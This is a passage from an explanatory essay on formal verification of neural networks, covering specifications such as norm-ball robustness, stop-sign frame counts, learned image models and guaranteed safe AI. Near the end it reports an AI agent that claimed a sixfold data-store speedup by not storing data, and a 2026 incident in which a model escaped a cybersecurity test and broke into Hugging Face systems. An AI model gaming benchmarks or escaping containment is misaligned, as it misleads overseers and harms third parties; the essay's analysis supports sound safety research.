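Suppose m = 1 kilogram, l = 1 metre and g = 9.8, and the pendulum is 0.5 metres below its pivot with an angular velocity of 1. Its energy is −4.9 + 0.5 = −4.4. The network predicts that it will next be 0.52 metres below the pivot with an angular velocity of 1.2. The predicted energy is −5.096 + 0.72 = −4.376, which is too high, although the prediction looks plausible because a falling pendulum speeds up. Any angular velocity above about 1.18 at that height would break the law.

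The energy condition is quadratic, so a verifier for linear specifications cannot check it directly. Qin and colleagues replace it with a looser convex condition that an optimizer can handle, so their method is sound but incomplete. The specification also does not fully describe a pendulum. A network that always predicts a pendulum hanging motionless at its lowest point satisfies the energy condition everywhere, because no state has less energy.

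Qin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to classifiers. It may be acceptable for a self-driving car to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They therefore suggest assigning a severity to each kind of mistake and limiting the expected severity. For a program that reads handwritten amounts and adds them up, they limit the expected error in the total. Unlike the constant-class requirement, both limits depend on how people will use the answer.

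### A stop sign over 41 frames

The requirement that a car stop at a stop sign shows what this approach would involve for a camera. At 50 km/h, the car travels 13.9 metres per second. If it takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 4) ≈ 6.9 + 24.1 ≈ 31 metres

to stop. If the sign is visible from 60 metres, the car has 29 metres, or about 2.1 seconds, in which to recognize it. At 20 frames per second, that is about 41 frames.

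Suppose the car brakes once three consecutive frames have shown a stop sign. The requirement then becomes:

for every approach x₁, …, x₄₁ possible under the conditions of use, there is a k ≤ 39 such that f(x_k), f(x_{k+1}) and f(x_{k+2}) are all "stop sign".

A second condition has to forbid three such answers in a row where there is no sign, because otherwise a network that always answers "stop sign" would pass. Robustness of each frame is a different property:

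for every k ≤ 41 and every x with ‖x − x_k‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x_k).

A network that misses the sign in all 41 frames can satisfy this, and the car will drive through the junction. Conversely, a network can get the first 38 frames wrong and not be robust on any of them, and the car will still stop if the last three answers are right. (If someone has knocked the sign down, neither specification helps.)

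Misses in successive frames are likely to be correlated, so 41 chances don't make a failure nearly impossible. A branch that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, and low sun can spoil the whole approach. If the network missed the sign in 10% of frames, the probability of missing it in all 41 would be 10⁻⁴¹ only if the misses were independent.

To write this requirement, engineers need to know:

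- the car's speed;
- the delay between recognizing the sign and braking;
- how hard the car can brake on the actual road surface, with its actual tyres and load;
- the distance from which the sign is visible, given bends, trees and parked lorries;
- the frame rate and the rule for combining frames;
- what the camera can record during an approach.

Small changes in these facts have a large effect on the number of frames. At 60 km/h the car has 20 frames instead of 41. At 50 km/h on a slippery road that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, it has 6.

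Every item except the last is a number that engineers can measure. These numbers are enough to prove that the car will stop if it recognizes the sign at least 31 metres away, and the proof would be simpler than the car-following proof in ARCH-COMP. The last item is a data manifold of image sequences, and like the manifold of single images, it has no formula.

### Stating the conditions of use

The stop-sign requirement depends largely on what is "possible under the conditions of use." An operational design domain specifies the conditions in which a system's developer intends it to work. The term comes from self-driving cars, and European aviation guidance on machine learning has adopted it. Developers describe the conditions as parameters with ranges, such as speed, altitude or visibility, and have to show that their training and test data cover those ranges.

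Bak and Tran's analysis shows how a proof can depend on such a statement. They took the operating conditions of the ACAS Xu networks from the ranges used in training, which covered distances up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200, and all angles. In this domain the system is unsafe. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second, they could prove safety in about 32 minutes, though only for the version with rounded inputs. With ownship speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system.

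A developer could therefore obtain a proof by narrowing the domain, but few unmanned aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h). A drone operator can at least see what the proof leaves out by comparing the drone's speed with the stated range, and can measure coverage by counting the flight hours within it. These checks are harder to make when the specification is a radius of 8/255.

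An operational design domain also defines when a system should change its behaviour. If fog reduces the distance at which the stop sign is visible from 60 to 45 metres, a car at 50 km/h has only 20 frames left in which to recognize it. If the car slows to 30 km/h, it needs 13 metres to stop and has 77 frames. The car has to measure visibility to adjust its speed this way, so the specification also depends on a visibility sensor.

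## Specifications learned from data about the environment

Engineers have no formula for the images a car's camera may record as the car approaches a stop sign, but they can collect examples. Researchers have found ways to turn such examples into regions over which a verifier can check a network.

### Changes with a few parameters

Some changes to an image have a simple formula. Adding the same amount β to every pixel makes a picture brighter or darker. As β runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the altered pictures form a straight line segment in the space of all images. The smallest l-infinity ball containing this segment has a radius of 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, which is large enough to include pictures of other things. A specification that covers only the segment avoids this problem.

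Rotation also has a single parameter, the angle, but the rotated pictures form a curve, and verifiers need regions with flat sides. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem for rotating, shifting, scaling and slanting a picture, and for combining these with changes in brightness and contrast.

Each pixel of a rotated picture takes its value from some point in the original. That point usually lies between four pixels, so the value is a weighted average of the four, and it follows a curve as the angle changes. An older method recorded only the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the whole range of angles. This gives a box, which is loose for the same reason as interval bounds: it treats the pixels as independent, although one angle determines them all. Balunović and colleagues' program, DeepG, instead traps each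 pixel's curve between two straight lines. It finds the lower line in three steps:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at some randomly chosen angles, and fit a line that stays as close as possible below those values.
2. Compute a guaranteed limit on how far the line rises above the true curve at any other angle.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

For one pixel and angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians, the fitted line was 1.07 − 0.9φ. It rose above the curve by at most 0.10, so lowering it by that amount gave the final bound, 0.97 − 0.9φ.

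For rotations of MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees in either direction, DeepG's lines certified 87.8% of the correctly classified test images, compared with 7.1% for the boxes. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the lines certified 77.0% and the boxes certified none.

Balunović and colleagues also tested whether norm-ball training protects a network against these shifts. They tried 100 random shifts of each digit. An ordinary network misclassified at least one shifted version of 52.0% of the digits, and an adversarially trained network did so for 45.5%. Training on randomly shifted digits reduced this to 4.0%, but adding norm-ball training to that raised the share of digits the verifier could certify from 46.5% to 77.0%.

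The largest network they certified has 558,000 neurons. The verifier certified 82.2% of the images for rotations of up to 2 degrees, but it took about 27 minutes per image, and the network was only 40.2% accurate. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) evaluates popular ImageNet classifiers on combinations of rotation, shifting and scaling.

Somebody still has to choose the range of angles, but an engineer can measure how far a camera mount may tilt.

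### Learning the changes from pairs of images

Frost on a lens and a lamp on the other side of the room change a picture in ways that no short formula describes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such changes from examples:

1. Collect pairs of images that show the same thing under different conditions.
2. Train an encoder, a network that receives both images of a pair and compresses the difference between them into a short list of numbers, called a latent code.
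3. Together with the encoder, train a decoder g, which receives the first image x and the code z and has to reproduce the second image. The training also pulls the codes towards a common centre.
4. Draw an l2 ball around that centre, large enough to contain the codes of other pairs that were not used in training.

The perturbation set of an image x is then everything the decoder can produce from codes in the ball:

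S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

This is still a norm ball, but moving through it adds fog or blur to a clear picture instead of altering pixels independently. The radius is also meaningful, because one can count how many of the observed changes have codes inside it.

In one experiment, Wong and Kolter used CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of artificial blur, weather and digital damage at their highest severity. A ball of radius 10.2 contains the codes of three quarters of these changes. The last column below gives accuracy when an attacker searches that ball for the worst code.

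| Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 10.1% |
| Against l-infinity changes | 89.7% | 71.2% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 17.8% |
| Against the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 55.6% |

As expected, the last network does best on the set it was trained for. It also beats the network trained directly on the corrupted images in every column, and it loses hardly any accuracy on unaltered images.

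The figures in the last column come from an attack and are not proven. To get certificates, Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing to the latent code instead of the pixels. Their most robust smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at radius 3.9, and a ball of that radius contains half the codes. At radius 10.2, it could certify no images. The codes for fog, frost and snow lie beyond radius 5, so a certificate at 3.9 covers mostly blur and compression.

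A second experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lightings. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. A network trained under one fixed lighting labelled 37.2% of pixels correctly in the test photographs, and 14.9% under the worst lighting in the full learned set. Training against the learned set raised these figures to 41.7% and 35.4%. With smoothing, the certified accuracy was only 12.4% at a radius that contains half of the lighting changes, but this guarantee covers realistic changes in lighting.

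Wong and Kolter test the learned sets in two ways. For each changed image in the test data, they search the ball for the code that reproduces it best, which shows whether the set leaves out real changes. They also draw codes at random to see whether the set assigns real changes a reasonable probability. On the first test, the corrupted photographs had an average error of 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixels between 0 and 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.07, or 18 brightness steps. That is quite close for an image covered in artificial fog, but it is more than twice the usual l-infinity radius, so a network could still classify the real image and its nearest copy in the set differently.

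They also prove that a sufficiently well-trained model of this kind will do well on both tests. The proof applies only to pairs like those in the data, so it does not cover a type of lamp that was never photographed.

### Measuring what people tolerate

A perturbation set that contains every observed change may be too demanding, because some fog is so thick that nobody could recognize the object behind it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the limit by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their informal requirement is that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the network's either.

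Hu and colleagues first used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to decide which image changes matter for safety. Of 50 changes in two software collections, 45 matched an entry on the list, and they chose eight for the experiment: frost, defocus blur, noise, compression, colour jitter, and changes in brightness, contrast and colour balance.

About 2,000 people online then looked at original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. To compare different kinds of alteration, Hu and colleagues used a measure of visual change that runs from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1. They sorted the photographs by this measure and found the point where accuracy dropped significantly. For photographs from ImageNet, that point was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for colour jitter.

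Each limit leads to two conditions on a network. Within the limit, its accuracy on altered images must be at least as high as on the originals. Its answers must also stay the same at least as often as they do under barely visible changes. Hu and colleagues set a separate limit for this comparison, based on when people begin to change their answers. The second condition requires no labels, so an operator can check it on new images.

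None of the 13 networks tested met the conditions with 95% confidence, but not all of the failures were large. With noise added, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. A network passes only if the test shows with 95% confidence that its accuracy does not fall at all, so a network whose accuracy stayed exactly the same would fail about 95% of the time through sampling error. Some of the failures were substantial. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed within the range people tolerate.

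Hu and colleagues check their conditions by sampling, so they have no certificates. The conditions also concern averages over many images, so a network can meet them and still fail on a particular frosty photograph. The limits apply only to the kind of image that participants saw. For compression, the limit was 0.94 on ImageNet photographs but 0.60 on the small, blurry ones in CIFAR-10. A manufacturer with a new camera might have to repeat the experiment, though each answer takes only a moment.

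### A runway model joined to a controller

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned model of images to prove a closed-loop property. In its example, an aircraft taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. A network takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

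Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway would normally require a description of every image that looks like a runway. Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator, a network that draws the runway as seen from a given position and heading:

1. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway.
2. They trained the generator together with a second network that tried to tell its images from the simulator's. The generator receives p, θ and two extra numbers, which account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
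3. They trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the verifier could not handle the original.
4. They fed the generator's output into the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of one for every pixel.
5. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
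6. From these angles and the equations of motion, they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step by step.

The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The method is inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. For many of these, probably no controller could keep the aircraft on the runway. An aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing 20 degrees outwards crosses the edge in about 0.3 seconds.

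Katz and colleagues reduced the original colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale (Cai, Fan and Bak, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, 2024). This cut each image from 216,000 values to 128.

### What the runway proof assumes

Let G(s, z) be the image that the generator draws for state s (the position and heading) and extra numbers z. Let h(s, ξ) be the image that the real camera records in state s under conditions ξ, such as the light and the marks on the tarmac. The proof covers every G(s, z) with z in a chosen box Z. It carries over to the real aircraft if the equations of motion are right and

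for every state s and all conditions ξ met in use, there is a z in Z such that G(s, z) = h(s, ξ).

The generator must be able to produce every image that matters. The proof still holds without an exact match if the controller's steering angle for each real image lies within the range calculated for that cell, but this weaker condition is also a claim about real images.

Analysing the networks cannot establish either condition. If the airport resurfaces the runway or it snows, the controller and the generator do not change, so the proof is still valid, but the camera will record images that the generator may be unable to produce. Whether the assumption holds depends on the runway, which is not part of either network. Proving the assumption mathematically would require a formula for the data manifold, which nobody has.

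A poor generator can make the proof easier, because a controller has fewer ways to fail when its input images vary less. For example, one of the small generators that Katz and colleagues trained produced only images of runway between the dashes of the centre line. Successful verification is therefore not evidence for the assumption.

Katz and colleagues tested this assumption by using the verifier to find the generated image nearest to each of the 10,000 simulator images. This test exposed the generator that left out the dashes. They also found that the controller behaved similarly on generated and simulator images, both in its estimates and in nine simulated runs. But the distance test used the same images that had trained the generator, so it doesn't show how closely the generator can match new ones. All the images also came from a simulator and from one stretch of runway.

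The choice of Z also affects the result. The two extra numbers originally ranged from −1 to 1. After seeing their first verification results, Katz and colleagues noticed strange artefacts in images near the ends of this range and narrowed it to −0.8 to 0.8. The change was reasonable because no camera would record those artefacts and the distances to the simulator images hardly changed. But it was a decision about the environment, so anyone who relies on the proof should know about it.

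Testing on new images gives a statistical guarantee at best. If 10,000 independently chosen images all pass, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images from the same source would fail. At that failure rate, a controller that reads one image per second could still receive an image outside the model about once an hour. The guarantee no longer holds when the source changes, for instance in winter.

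A norm ball could make the assumption easier to meet. If the verifier covers every image within a distance r of a generated one, the generator only has to produce an image within r of each real one. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with noise of this kind in future work. The radius would then serve to cover the generator's errors, and engineers could test whether it does.

### Emergency braking

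Cai and colleagues later introduced a benchmark set on a road rather than a runway, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from 32-by-32-pixel camera images, and another controls how hard the car brakes, updating 20 times per second. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and a grid divides these starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

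In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) improved both the verification and the image model. For the grey version of the benchmark, they kept Cai and colleagues' generator and combined several analysis methods, including one that works backwards from collisions. For the colour version, they trained a new image model.

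| Images and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved | Computing time on graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 hours |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 hours |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 hours |

The collisions are mostly weak evidence about the controller. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so from 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same formula, roughly 32% of the starting states leave too little room for any controller to stop in time. Nearly all the unresolved colour cells are ones the researchers have not yet analysed. They estimate that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 hours in total.

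The new image model addresses a weakness of the runway generator. The generator's two extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what weather a range from −0.8 to 0.8 covers. Akinwande and colleagues call their model a stochastic world model, and its inputs are physical quantities with stated ranges, such as the lighting. This was possible because the training images came from a driving simulator that records the conditions for each image. The proof then covers a stated range of conditions, much like an operational design domain. It also allows the conditions to change from one image to the next, though real light usually changes more slowly. Akinwande and colleagues also describe a 2025 model by Yuang Geng and others that produces exactly one image per state, which makes it easier to verify but leaves out all variation in light and weather.

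The colour model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the generator it replaces, but it reproduces the scene more accurately. On images not used in training, its structural similarity to the simulator's images was 0.823 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.489 for the generator.

The network in the car itself is also easier to verify if it is small. For the colour results, a simple network replaced the benchmark's original one for estimating distance. In a separate test with about 10 hours of computing, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with a simple network whose average error was 0.384 metres, but only 10 with a network of the original size, whose average error was 0.166 metres. A manufacturer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one it can verify.

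Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera, and they have trained and tested it only on simulated images. Even on those, the root mean square difference between the colour model's images and the simulator's was 0.118, or about 30 brightness steps if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1 and 15 if they are scaled from −1 to 1. Better-chosen lighting values might bring some of the images closer. But an l-infinity ball wide enough to cover even a 15-step difference would have nearly twice the usual radius of 8/255, and the verifier would have to prove the controller safe throughout such a ball around every image the model can produce.

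## What the case shows about specifications in general

Norm-ball robustness is only one specification, but the evidence about it suggests a wider conclusion. The argument has four steps:

1. People can write a norm-ball specification while knowing almost nothing about the deployment environment.
2. A network can satisfy it and still fail to do what its users need.
3. The specifications that came closer to those needs did so by adding facts about the environment.
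4. Useful specifications for systems that act in the world therefore need such facts, and an AI that only proves theorems has to get them from somewhere else.

### How far the example supports the conclusion

A norm-ball specification is easy to write. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls robustness the most-studied property of neural networks, partly because it is "generic in nature". Writing a good norm-ball specification takes more knowledge, because somebody has to find out how much a picture can change before people would relabel it. The labelled examples also come from the world. The specification therefore depends on facts about the environment, but its author doesn't have to state or check them.

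One of Albarghouthi's examples shows how easily a formula can differ from its intended meaning. He wants a classifier to give the same answer when a picture gets slightly brighter or darker, but he writes this as an l-infinity ball of radius 0.1, which lets each pixel change independently. A counterexample might therefore be a speckled image that no uniform change in brightness could produce.

Plenty of evidence shows that norm-ball robustness isn't enough, but the failures have different causes. With the relabelled MNIST digits, the specification left out how people read handwriting. With fog and re-filmed boxing matches, it left out inputs the network would receive. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper about AI agents that write software, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the first problem the requirement gap, the difference between what people want and what somebody wrote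 down, and the second the model gap, the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. Better data about fog would not have helped with the digits, so the "facts about the environment" in the argument have to include facts about what people want and how they judge.

Activation patterns may be an exception to the claim that better specifications added facts. They covered far more test images of the digit 1 than norm balls did, without any new information about handwriting. But they can also carry over the network's own mistakes. They are therefore an exception only if "better" means covering more inputs rather than ensuring correct answers. The specifications that dealt with outcomes, such as avoiding a collision or staying on the road, all relied on stated or learned facts about the environment.

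Norm-ball robustness is also only one example, and researchers adopted it largely because it was convenient. Its failure doesn't show that every specification written without knowledge of the environment must fail. Somebody might invent a better one, and ruling that out would take an argument that doesn't depend on this example.

### Why outcomes depend on the environment

The car in the stop-sign example needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it stops in time if it recognizes a sign 40 metres ahead. If worn brakes slow it at only 2 m/s² instead of 4, it needs 55 metres and drives through the junction. In both cases, the camera records the same images up to the moment of braking, and the network gives the same correct answers.

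In the notation of Seshia and colleagues, let Φ be a requirement about what happens in the world, and let φ be a property of the system S that doesn't mention the environment. Suppose there are two possible environments, E₁ and E₂, with

S ∥ E₁ ⊨ Φ but S ∥ E₂ ⊭ Φ.

Since φ doesn't mention the environment, S has this property in both environments or in neither. A proof of φ therefore can't establish Φ unless somebody uses a fact about the world to rule out E₂. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a model of the world, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs, whereas people often care about how outcomes depend on inputs.

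The argument doesn't apply to requirements that a system meets in every possible environment. Such requirements exist, but they are often trivial for a system that acts in the world. For example, a car that cannot move meets the requirement that it never run a stop sign.

An AI that only proves theorems could not find out how good the car's brakes are. But it could work out which facts matter, which is more than the argument suggests. From the speed and the reaction time, it could prove that the car stops within 40 metres if it brakes at 2.92 m/s² or more. Somebody would then only have to measure the car's deceleration. But the theorem assumes constant braking, and the prover can't tell from its axioms whether real brakes fade as they heat up.

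### Specifications that need few facts or none

Some useful properties concern only symbols. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains exactly the same items as its input, whatever the items stand for and whoever uses the list. Even here, it is easy to leave something out. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Ayushi Agarwal, 2026) uses sorting as a model of provable correctness but mentions only that the output is in order, a condition that a program would also satisfy by always returning an empty list.

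Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. For all 65,536 pairs of inputs, the output must be (x + y) mod 256, so 200 + 100 gives 44. If that is all anybody wants, the specification captures it completely, and both the requirement gap and the model gap are closed. If somebody also cares about the circuit's speed, power consumption or behaviour in heat, the specification has to include facts about the physical device.

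Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. It is valuable because attackers often exploit such errors, and specifying it requires no description of the attackers. It does require an accurate description of the programming language and the machine, and low-level proofs can fail when that description is wrong. For example, Krentsel and colleagues mention proofs that data will survive a crash, which may assume that a storage device saves data in a way the actual device does not.

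Another candidate is the equivalence of two networks. Engineers who replace a large network with a faster one might want a proof that both always give the same answer:

for all x, class(f(x)) = class(g(x)).

Requiring a new network to be equivalent to an old one needs no facts about the environment, but Albarghouthi points out that equivalence is very unlikely to hold, since the networks would have to agree even on meaningless noise. His more practical version requires agreement only on slightly altered versions of a chosen set of images, but choosing that set requires facts about the environment. Equivalence also transfers any faults of the old network to the new one, so it is a useful specification only if there is already a good reason to trust the original.

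### A few facts or a model of the world

Many specifications require some facts about the world but nothing close to a general model of it. To find collisions in the ACAS Xu system, Bak and Tran needed the aircraft's turn rates and speed ranges, the equations of motion, and a few assumptions about sensors and the intruder. They didn't need to know who was on board or why the aircraft were flying.

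Albarghouthi suggests checking that a network which tracks footballers doesn't put Ronaldo on the right of the pitch in one video frame and on the left in the next. Engineers could write this specification using a player's speed and the video's frame rate. A player running at 10 metres per second, filmed at 25 frames per second, moves 0.4 metres between frames, so any larger jump is an error, after allowing for measurement. The specification doesn't define what a footballer looks like, so it can't guarantee that the network is tracking the right person, but it can still catch a serious mistake.

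A specification must cover many more facts when a system's outputs can affect almost anything. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so a full specification would need a very detailed model of the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but that would take a reliable way to read its beliefs. The argument from norm-ball robustness therefore supports a modest conclusion about narrow systems, and a much more demanding one only for systems with very broad effects.

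### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that safety proofs need knowledge of the environment, and make that knowledge an explicit part of the proof. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The result may be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

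"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At Level 0 there is no model, and assumptions about the world remain hidden in the training data. A norm-ball certificate seems to belong here. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, which fits the runway generator. At Level 3, human experts have fully checked the model, and at Level 4 there is a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, but it doesn't need one because the specification holds in every possible world. The sorting program comes close to this, if we ignore the computer that runs it.

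Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If a model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, then the system is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If tests put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the runway model's ε, the guarantee at one image per second is 99.5% over 16 seconds but only about 34% over an hour. The formula shows how accurate the model has to be, but ε still has to come from observation.

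They also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which they could do only if accurate models of the world were possible. This is less convincing, because an AI with a harmful plan has to predict only the results of that plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to inspect.

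People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a *set* of things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. A wider set makes the model more trustworthy, but it can also make the property false, as happened with VerticalCAS when the tools allowed for the pilot's worst response.

### Does the world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. He was giving his personal views, and he isn't against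 formal verification as one method among several.

Moving a problem can be worthwhile if the new version is easier to check. With the simulated car in a crosswind, the question of whether the controller is safe became a question about road width, sensor error and how fast the wind changes, all of which people can measure. With the runway generator, the new question was whether a network can generate every image a camera might record, which is hardly easier to answer than the original question. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strong where the world model is hard to test and weak where it consists of a few measurable quantities. Threat modelling is also one way to find out what a world model should include.

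Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This is correct for today's tools. Hatfield-Dodds also says that a proof is irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but this is too strong, since Murray found that rounding made little difference to most ordinary networks at 32-bit precision.

Andrew Dickson, another critic, doubts that anyone will soon have models good enough for the threats that matter most. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software for internal errors, but this guaranteed nothing about the parachute, the terrain or a faulty transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Modelling biology is harder still. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell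 simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the starting state of the body or brain. Dickson expects AI to help more with finding proofs than with collecting this kind of knowledge.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem of starting conditions in a footnote. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone, so those facts must come from observation, with allowance for uncertainty.

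Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that engineers don't have to predict everything, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. He suggests putting a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world. The AI must submit each action with a proof that it meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and blocks the action if the check fails. Nobody then has to analyse the AI's billions of parameters, which answers Hatfield-Dodds's point about size. The gatekeeper still needs a specification that distinguishes safe actions from dangerous ones.

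The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA to order. Omohundro and Max Tegmark had proposed such machines with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a given piece of DNA is harmless to people, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson raises a similar objection. Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark meant only a proof that the machine makes nothing outside a list of sequences approved by a safety board.

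This makes the proof far more realistic, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no knowledge of biology. But the safety board has to supply that knowledge, and the proof is only as reliable as the board's list. The board would also have to approve each new sequence before researchers could make it, and consider whether somebody could join several permitted sequences into a harmful one. Omohundro's answer therefore supports the conclusion that theorem provers must get their facts from elsewhere, but it also shows that a well-chosen design can greatly reduce the facts they need. It doesn't cover every use his co-authors have in mind. For automated medical research, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that limits how harmful a newly identified molecule can be, and a list of known molecules can't establish that limit.

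### Who checks the specification?

Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI system that had to make a data store faster. It reported about six times the original speed by not storing the data. The benchmark generated its test values from a formula, so the program kept only the formula's starting number and recalculated each value on request. The specification had a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its users give it, and a model gap, because the test values were predictable. The program would have passed formal verification, because it met every written requirement under the test conditions.

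They argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People can't state everything they want in advance, and they often discover what they want only after seeing what a system does. Even a complete formal description of the environment would be a model, and a proof can cover everything in that model but can't show that nothing important is missing from it. This is an argument, not a theorem, but it is hard to see how a proof could rule out such omissions.

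An assumption can also fail because somebody attacks it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators had assumed the test environment was isolated. Any safety proof based on that assumption would have stopped applying as soon as the model got out. Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving each important assumption its own monitor, which can trigger a response before anything visibly goes wrong.

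Turning ordinary language into formal specifications is another weak point. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on safety-critical work, notes that this step may be unnecessary if the original requirement is already formal, such as a precise rule for the layout of a data file. When the requirement is in natural language, the paper leaves the final decision to authorized people, because no computation can determine whether the formula captures the requirement.

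AI translation into formal languages has had limited success so far. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), over 90% of machine translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, were grammatically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. The survey takes these figures from earlier studies, so newer models may do better. A grammatically correct translation with the wrong meaning is particularly dangerous because the verifier will accept it.

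Often there is no specification to translate into formal terms. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal methods company Galois, argues this about most software. It opens with aliens who will spare humanity only if people produce a fully verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Humanity succeeds with unlimited money and mathematicians, because some tasks are merely expensive. Money helps less when nobody has decided what a system is supposed to do.

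Other researchers want AI systems to learn world models that people can verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that this is feasible, citing work in which researchers could measure the error a learned model introduces by simplifying its environment. But the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds little direct evidence so far about the safety of such models, and warns against extending results from simulation to unrestricted use. The survey judges a model by whether it is accurate enough for the decisions that depend on it, rather than by its general accuracy.

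### A claimed proof of impossibility

Agarwal makes a stronger claim than any of these critics, arguing that no procedure for certifying an AI system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be at once sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (certifying every aligned one) and tractable (with a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system). Agarwal argues that any two of these properties are possible together, and offers two independent reasons why all three are not.

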